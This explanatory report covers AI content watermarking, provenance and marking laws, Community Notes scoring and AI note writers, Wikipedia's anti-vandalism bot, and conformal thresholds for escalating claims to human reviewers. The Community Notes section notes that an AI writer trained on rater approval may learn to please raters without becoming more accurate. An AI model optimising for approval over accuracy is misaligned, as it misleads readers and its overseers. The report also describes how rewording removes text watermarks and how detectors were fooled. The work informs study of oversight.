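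The random scores favour each word equally often, so neither gains an advantage on average, which is why this mode can leave the quality of the text unchanged. The real system runs more rounds than this example. It has the same difficulty as the green list when the model is almost certain of the next word, because the candidates are then nearly always identical.

SynthID-Text's developers compared about 20 million Gemini responses from live chats and found that one mode of the watermark caused no loss of quality, according to Nature Asia. Another mode lowers quality slightly in exchange for a stronger signal. In tests on several public models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than earlier watermarks and added very little computing time. The chat experiment is strong evidence that users won't notice the watermark, but it doesn't measure how well the signal survives editing. Google DeepMind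 (2024) itself wrote that SynthID isn't a complete solution.

### How well watermarks survive editing

Editing weakens a text watermark because each new word is green only by chance. If a rewrite left half of the 200 tokens in the earlier example to chance, about 115 would be green instead of 130. The z value would fall from 4.2 to 2.1, and about one unmarked text in 50 would score at least that high. With the watermark this weak, a detector would need about 800 tokens to reach 4.2 again.

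Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that rewording or translation can remove a text watermark almost completely, while image watermarks can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots. Image watermarks are harder to remove because a picture holds far more data than a paragraph, so a program can spread the signal over many pixels without a viewer noticing.

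In a small test by NewsGuard, Gemini recognised all five images from Google's Nano Banana Pro as AI-generated after NewsGuard had removed the visible marks. This result is encouraging, but with only five images it is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. General-purpose chatbots often do badly at detecting AI-generated media. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of fake videos made with Sora, and that Grok attributed one to a fictional news programme called "Sora News".

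Users checking a file also need to find the right detector, because each one looks for its own company's signal. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six and fooled all but one. A negative result therefore means little, because the file could come from another company's model or have lost its watermark. A detector that fails against deliberate evasion can still catch careless uploads. A positive result is much better evidence that someone used an AI tool on the file, but they may only have edited a genuine photo.

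### Records of data and retrieval

A dataset's version history shows who changed what and when. In a common design, each version includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old version changes every later hash. This exposes the alteration only if somebody outside the organisation has kept a later hash, because the organisation could otherwise rebuild the whole chain. Version histories also help reviewers distinguish outdated figures from copying errors. Suppose the county corrects its traffic count from 14,000 to 13,600 in March. A reviewer who finds 14,000 in a report written in February can see that the author copied the figure correctly and that it is now out of date.

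Many datasets combine material from earlier ones, so their history can be hard to reconstruct. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers use to train language models. Experts, with some help from software, recorded each dataset's identity, characteristics, sources and licence. The team also published a tool for exploring the results. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of datasets had no licence information.

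Such an audit can reveal that two supposedly separate datasets share a source, but it can't show that anyone took the original measurements. This audit examined datasets used to train models, whereas a reviewer of AI-retrieved information usually needs to trace the source of one particular figure.

The most useful record for checking what an AI assistant read would be a log of its work. Each entry could contain the search terms, the time, the web address, a hash or copy of the page, the passages given to the model, and the model's version. A user sees only the address, and the page may have changed since the assistant read it.

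Suppose an assistant reports 41,000 vehicles for the Merrow bridge, but the county survey now lists 14,000. If the saved page contains 41,000, the county has since corrected its figure. If the saved page contains 14,000 but the passage sent to the model contains 41,000, the software extracted the number wrongly. If both contain 14,000, the model made the mistake. Each case needs a different repair, but the final answer alone doesn't show which one occurred. Hirsch and colleagues needed records like the saved page and passage to trace errors in research agents to individual components.

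A log can't make up for a bad source, because an assistant that retrieved the forged survey would record the retrieval accurately. Logs also contain users' questions, which may reveal an illness or a lawsuit. A company could reduce this privacy risk by storing the questions separately and deleting them sooner, but reviewers would then find it harder to trace errors caused by a badly worded search.

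### Who decides which sources are reliable

Provenance records identify a source, but a reader who has never heard of the source also needs some idea of how reliable it is. Companies such as NewsGuard sell ratings of news sites, and Wikipedia's volunteers discuss which publications its articles may cite. Developers of AI assistants also judge sources when they choose how to rank pages, usually without publishing their rules.

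Site ratings work well against networks of fake local newspapers, because one decision about a site covers every story on it. They are less useful for judging individual claims. Suppose 2% of claims on highly rated sites and 20% of claims on poorly rated sites are false, and a search returns 90 claims from highly rated sites and 10 from poorly rated ones. On average, excluding the poorly rated sites would remove two of the 3.8 false claims, along with eight true ones. The other 1.8 false claims would remain, and their sites' good ratings could make them seem more credible.

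A site's rating also can't show whether an article is still current. Copilot's outdated answer about a bird flu vaccine trial, for instance, cited the BBC. New and small publications may not have a rating yet, and an assistant that treats unrated sites as unreliable could exclude the only newspaper with a reporter in Merrow. The reasons for a rating should therefore be public, and publishers need a way to appeal.

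### Marking laws in Europe and California

The European Union and California now require many companies to mark AI-generated content.

| In force from | Where | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of newly marketed generative systems | Put machine-readable marks on audio, images, video and text |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Organisations and professionals that publish AI content | Label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest |
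| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers with over a million monthly users | Put hidden marks on images, video and audio, offer a visible mark and provide a free detection tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers of generative systems marketed before 2 August | Put on the same machine-readable marks as newer systems |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data and show them to users |
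| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and recording devices | Offer users a hidden provenance mark |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the European duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the later date for older systems. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists several exceptions to the marking duty, including source code, short strings of text and output that only other machines will process, so the notes that research agents pass to one another may carry no mark. Systems that only help with standard editing are also exempt. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

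Publishers don't have to label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it or an editor controls it, and somebody takes legal responsibility for publication. The European Commission specifies that the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, so a spelling check isn't enough. The kind of approval that let invented references into official reports would probably not qualify if nobody had examined the content. Even a proper review can miss an error, and readers then get no label to warn them.

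The Commission announced a voluntary code that describes one way to comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code generally requires signatories to combine signed metadata with hidden watermarks, because no single technique is sufficient. This is sensible, since a watermark may survive an upload that deletes the metadata, and metadata can hold details that a watermark can't. About 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to Paul Weiss, another law firm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text and experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

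California's rules don't cover text, so they do little to help readers tell whether a language model wrote a web article. For images, video and audio, they go further than Article 50 in some respects, because the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853* adds duties for platforms and cameras. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) explains that platforms must let users view or download provenance data instead of removing them. If platforms comply, this should fix the failure that The Washington Post found. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* also covers companies that license a generator. If a licensee disables the marks, the provider must cancel the licence within 96 hours of finding out.

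These laws should mainly affect people who use ordinary commercial tools and have no reason to remove a mark. Such people far outnumber determined forgers, who won't add a mark whatever the law requires.

### Privacy and exclusion

A provenance record could endanger the person who made a file. A photographer who documents police violence may not want the photo to reveal their name, camera or location. Supporters of Content Credentials reply that nobody has to include a name. Creators on TikTok can add their names or remain anonymous (Fortune, 2024). *Identity Assertion*, a related specification from Creator Assertions, requires a signature for a person's identity that is separate from the camera's or editing program's.

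This reply answers only part of the objection, because a time, a place or an unusual device can identify someone even if their name is left out. Software should omit these details unless the user chooses to add them. Checking a file can also expose the person who submits it. The *California AI Transparency Act* addresses this by prohibiting providers of detection tools from retaining personal provenance data or keeping submitted files longer than necessary.

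The objection that requiring records excludes genuine material is harder to answer, because people with old phones and small publishers without certificates produce material that has none. If only 5% of the genuine videos a newsroom receives carry a record, a newsroom that accepts nothing else will reject the other 95%. Viewers already dismiss some real footage as AI-generated. Newsrooms can avoid making this worse by using valid records to save time and checking material without them in the usual way, for example by calling the person who filmed the event.

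The list of trusted certificate issuers raises a similar problem, because whoever controls it decides whose signatures count. ImgKey reports that the coalition has discussed what to do if a government insists on issuing certificates only to journalists it has licensed. Accepting that issuer would let the government decide which of the country's journalists look trustworthy, but rejecting it could leave even the licensed ones without a recognised signature. ImgKey's account is anonymous and therefore weak evidence that the discussion took place, but the dilemma exists whether or not it did. The coalition could reduce the problem by admitting several independent issuers in each country, so that a journalist refused by one can apply to another.

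## Field evidence on dividing the work between machines and people

On some large websites, software processes most items and people handle selected cases. One of the best-documented examples is Community Notes on the social platform X, where volunteers write short, sourced corrections to misleading posts. Since September 2025, AI systems have written notes too. X shows a note to the public only if volunteers who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful.

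### How Community Notes looks for agreement

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name, presents the model that X uses to combine the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is how readily a rater calls any note helpful, and i_n is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoints. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale that in practice resembles the political left-right spectrum. Software estimates all these terms from the ratings alone. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that the product of the two factors is positive when rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The product therefore accounts for approval that a note gets only because its raters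 share its viewpoint.

According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Any other note needs more ratings.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, the rater terms are 0, and every rater is at either −1 or +1. A note that averages 0.8 from each side has a note term of 0.5, so X shows it. A second note averages 1.0 from raters at +1 and 0.2 from raters at −1. Its note term is only 0.3, with a viewpoint factor of 0.4, so X doesn't show it. Even if 90% of the second note's raters were at +1, which would put its plain average at 0.92, above the first note's 0.8, its note term would still be 0.3.

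The real calculation also pulls the terms towards zero, and it penalises the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoint factors. This keeps the note term close to zero when a note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

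The model measures agreement, so it can reject a true note that one side dislikes or accept an error that both sides share. The evidence on accuracy is good but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it came out before AI systems began writing notes.

### Late notes and missing verdicts

Fact-checking notes reduce the spread of misleading posts, but most appear after much of the spread has happened. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimates that a note reduces a post's further spread by 62.0% on average. Half of the reposts in the first 36 hours happen within 5.75 hours, when only 13.5% of helpful notes are visible. A note that appeared at 5.75 hours and had the average effect would prevent about 31% of all reposts in the first 36 hours.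 In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median time to a post's first helpful note was 15.3 hours.

Writing notes faster can remove only part of the delay, because rating them also takes hours. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until somebody wrote a note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026), which used a different sample of health posts, reports 6.1–7.1 hours for writing and 6.4–7.3 hours for rating.

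*Beyond the Crowd* reports that 87.9% of notes never got a verdict and attributes this to a shortage of votes. That is only part of the explanation, because Miller and colleagues found that 46% of undecided notes already had at least ten ratings. More volunteers might not help those notes if the existing raters disagree.

Disagreement is a particular problem in politics. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* looked at more than 100 proposed notes on a false claim that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. Only about 2% had been rated helpful at that point. Some subjects also have no volunteers, and *Community Notes* (2025) points out that posts go unchecked in languages in which nobody writes notes.

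In July 2026, Elon Musk announced that X would send a direct message to anyone who had interacted with a post that later received a corrective note, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). These messages could correct some people's beliefs, but they can't undo reposts people have already made.

### Notes written by AI

Anyone can now connect an AI writer to Community Notes on X, although volunteers still decide which notes appear. A new writer must first pass tests on 50 notes. One test requires at least 95% of the notes to have working links, which checks that the sources exist but not that they support the notes. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its success rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A writer with a 10% success rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate may submit 500.

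Two outside evaluations seem to give opposite results on how AI notes compare with human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of their AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

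Differences in which posts AI and people write about probably explain much of the contrast. AI writers can only write about posts that users have flagged, which tend to attract more raters, whereas people can write about anything. R Street's figures imply that about 20% of AI notes got a verdict, compared with 13% of human notes. AI notes were about 1.56 times as likely to get a verdict, but only 1.30 times as likely to succeed once they had one. Li and Bakker's AI writer, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because it had to wait for users to flag a post, and two thirds of the human notes on posts with both kinds came first. The median AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

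When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly better on average than the human notes (0.21 and 0.18). Raters also thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language. But critical raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% and 22.6%), and more often as unnecessary (36.6% and 25.7%). The AI writer had often mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim.

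By June 2026, one AI writer had become the largest source of Community Notes on X. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, report that their Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of all ratings. It needed about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as all other writers combined. Part of the difference comes from a program that deletes a note when early ratings suggest it will fail. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had no note from a person and 30% had none from an AI, so people and AI each covered posts the other had missed.

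These evaluations mainly measure whether raters approve of the notes. This is a growing weakness because the Community Writer's developers trained one of its models on what raters had found helpful, and such a model may learn the tone and kinds of source that raters like without becoming more accurate. The concentration of writers adds to the risk. According to a headline in Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots write 50% of the notes, so one recurring mistake can now affect many of them. Somebody should repeat the 2024 accuracy study on AI notes.

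The limits on how much each writer may submit can also steer AI writers away from disputed subjects. The developer of the midterms bot had it write about health to increase its output. Its notes on harmless topics such as the causes of body odour did well, but notes explaining that COVID vaccines are safe were received with hostility. The bot also couldn't open many official election websites because they block automated visitors, so it had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information.

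### Wikipedia's automatic reverts

On Wikipedia, a program scores each edit and reverts it on its own if vandalism is very likely. Volunteers review less certain cases.

Reverting edits automatically and flagging them for human review require different thresholds. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017), a paper about Wikipedia's sister database, suggests that 90–99% of the edits a program reverts automatically should be damaging, even if it misses a lot of damage. When the program flags edits for people to check, it should catch most of the damage and can raise more false alarms. People were making about two edits a second, so the program had to score each one within a few seconds.

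A bot called ClueBot NG does most of the automatic reverting on English Wikipedia. Its operators choose the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, then use edits that people have labelled to find the matching threshold. In early trials, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism with a limit of 0.25% and about 40% with a limit of 0.1%, and the operators chose 0.1%. If 5,000 of 100,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would catch 2,000 of them and wrongly revert 95 good edits at the 0.1% limit. At 0.25%, it would catch 2,750 and wrongly revert about 238.

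Belani (2010), in *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia*, also considered a false alarm worse than a miss. A newcomer may not come back if the bot reverts an honest edit, but volunteers can still remove vandalism that the bot missed. Volunteers have had tools such as STiki, which scores edits (*VEWS*, 2015), and others that revert an edit with one click (*Even Good Bots Fight*, 2016).

ClueBot NG broke down four times in early 2011, and Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker later found that reverts took almost twice as long while it was down. People and other tools did eventually remove the damage. This is more encouraging than Gan and Gan's model, in which staff lose the skill to replace a failed checker, but the bot was only a few months old and the volunteers had never stopped reviewing edits themselves.

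The ClueBot NG figures are old and concern vandalism, which is often obvious. A false date in a fluent sentence with a plausible citation looks much more like a good edit, so a vandalism detector may give it a low score.

### Claim detection in newsrooms

Fact-checking organisations use software at an earlier stage, to find claims worth checking. ClaimBuster, developed at the University of Texas at Arlington, scores each sentence in a transcript by how much it deserves checking. Duke University's Reporters' Lab used it to email fact-checkers short lists of claims from television. Full Fact has built similar tools, which also match new claims to ones it has already checked. In both cases, journalists choose what to investigate and decide what is true.

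A program can send reviewers every sentence that scores above a threshold, but a short list of the highest-scoring sentences keeps their workload fixed. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sentences deserve a check, and the program flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,079 sentences, of which only 80 would be worth checking. A small newsroom can't read all 1,079 every day, but it can read the top 20. With a short list, though, important claims may go unread on a busy day.

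There is little evidence that such software helps. ClaimBuster's developers tested it on presidential debates and found that the sentences professional fact-checkers had chosen to check scored higher on average than the rest. This shows that the program can approximate journalists' choices, but it may also miss the same claims they do. No public study appears to have measured how many harmful claims newsrooms miss with and without the software.

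### Escalation with a statistical guarantee

An organisation can also choose its threshold for escalation, which means passing a claim from a checker to a reviewer, so that the error rate has a known limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method for this. In the simplest case, the checker gives each claim a suspicion score, accepts claims below a threshold and escalates the rest. The organisation takes n past claims whose truth it knows and counts how many false ones each threshold would have accepted. If that number is k and the limit is α, a threshold is allowed when:

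(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This follows from the formula in *Conformal Prediction* (2024). The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next claim is false and accepted. With 999 past claims and a limit of 5%, k + 1 can be at most 50, so the organisation picks the highest threshold that lets through no more than 49 false claims.

Suppose 150 of the 999 claims are false, and this threshold accepts 800 claims, 49 of them false. Reviewers then get the other 199, of which 101 are false. The 5% limit applies to accepted false claims as a share of all claims, which here is 49 out of 999, or 4.9%. Among accepted claims alone, 49 out of 800, or 6.1%, are false.

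The limit also has to be lower than the base rate of false claims. If only 20 of the 999 claims were false, the rule would accept every claim and still meet the 5% limit. A limit of 0.5% would allow only four accepted errors and force the organisation to escalate some claims.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) states the guarantee as a limit on the expected loss, which here is the probability that the next claim is both accepted and false. This probability is averaged over the sets of past claims the organisation might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. The average can also hide a dangerous error rate in one category. If 80% of claims are about sport and 20% are about medicine, accepted errors could make up 1% of the sports claims and 21% of the medical ones, and the overall rate would still be 5%. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method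 to limit losses in the worst cases, but it still requires new claims to resemble old ones.

The 5% limit holds only if past and new claims are exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. A sudden war, a new version of the assistant or a forger who has learned to get low scores would break this condition. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method by giving more weight to the most relevant past data, but its guarantee weakens as new data differ more from past data.

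Mistakes in the past labels also weaken the guarantee. If reviewers had recognised only 70% of the false claims, the actual number of errors would probably be about 70, or 7%, rather than the known 49. Once the rule is in use, reviewers see only escalated claims, so nobody would notice if the accepted ones got worse. Checking a small random sample of accepted claims would reveal this and provide new data for resetting the threshold.

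### Four review policies compared

| Policy | What it protects against best | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | Errors that no score would single out | Reviewers miss errors, and the queue may grow |
| Check a random sample | An unnoticed rise in the overall error rate | Almost every individual error gets through |
| Escalate by uncertainty | Errors with high suspicion scores | Errors with low scores get through |
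| Delay action until a check is done | Harm before anyone has checked | True information arrives late |

Escalation can save a lot of work when the checker is good. In the earlier example of 10,000 references an hour, having Claude Sonnet 4.6 screen them first cut the number of reviewers needed from 92 to 16. If reviewers catch 70% of the bad references they see, those 16 would catch about 128 of the 200 bad ones, while 92 reviewers checking everything would catch 140. The 16 might do better than that, because about 10% of the references they saw would be bad, instead of 2%, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. This calculation assumes that the checker performs as well in use as it did in the test.

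A random sample of 300 would catch only about four of the bad references, so it can't replace escalation. It is useful for measuring the overall error rate, within the bound described earlier, because the checker doesn't influence which items reviewers see.

Delay can be combined with any of the other policies. X and Wikipedia mostly publish first and correct later, although Wikipedia holds back newcomers' edits to some frequently vandalised pages until a trusted editor accepts them. Similarly, arXiv's moderators check papers before they are posted, and stock exchanges can pause trading before more trades go through. If 2% of claims are false, a delay holds up 49 true claims for every false one. That is justified for a drug dose or a court order, where an error can do irreversible harm, but not for a football score.

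An organisation that delays action until information is checked also needs a rule for items that nobody checks. X keeps a Community Note hidden until enough people agree on it, so most notes never appear. If a hospital handled all retrieved information this way, it would block most of what its doctors needed. If it instead released everything after an hour, unchecked information would get through whenever reviewers were busy.

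### Workload, responsibility and Article 14

An organisation can require a person to approve every item without giving anyone time to check them. If ten reviewers had to approve 10,000 claims an hour, each would have 3.6 seconds per claim, about a ninth of the time people took with short passages in the CSIRO experiment. The organisation could still blame a reviewer for missing an error, even though its own staffing decision made a proper check impossible.

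Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The high-risk category includes some tools for employers, police and courts. It can cover a tool that helps judges research facts and law, but usually not an ordinary search assistant. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

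The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

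Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate for reviewers and no maximum number of items per hour. Its requirement on automation bias may achieve little if a provider meets it with a general warning, since such warnings hardly changed behaviour in the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is more specific and requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do great harm.

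An organisation could test its oversight by planting known errors among the items its reviewers check and recording how many they catch at their normal pace. If they catch too few, the manager who sets the workload can slow the system down or hire more people, which an individual reviewer usually can't do.
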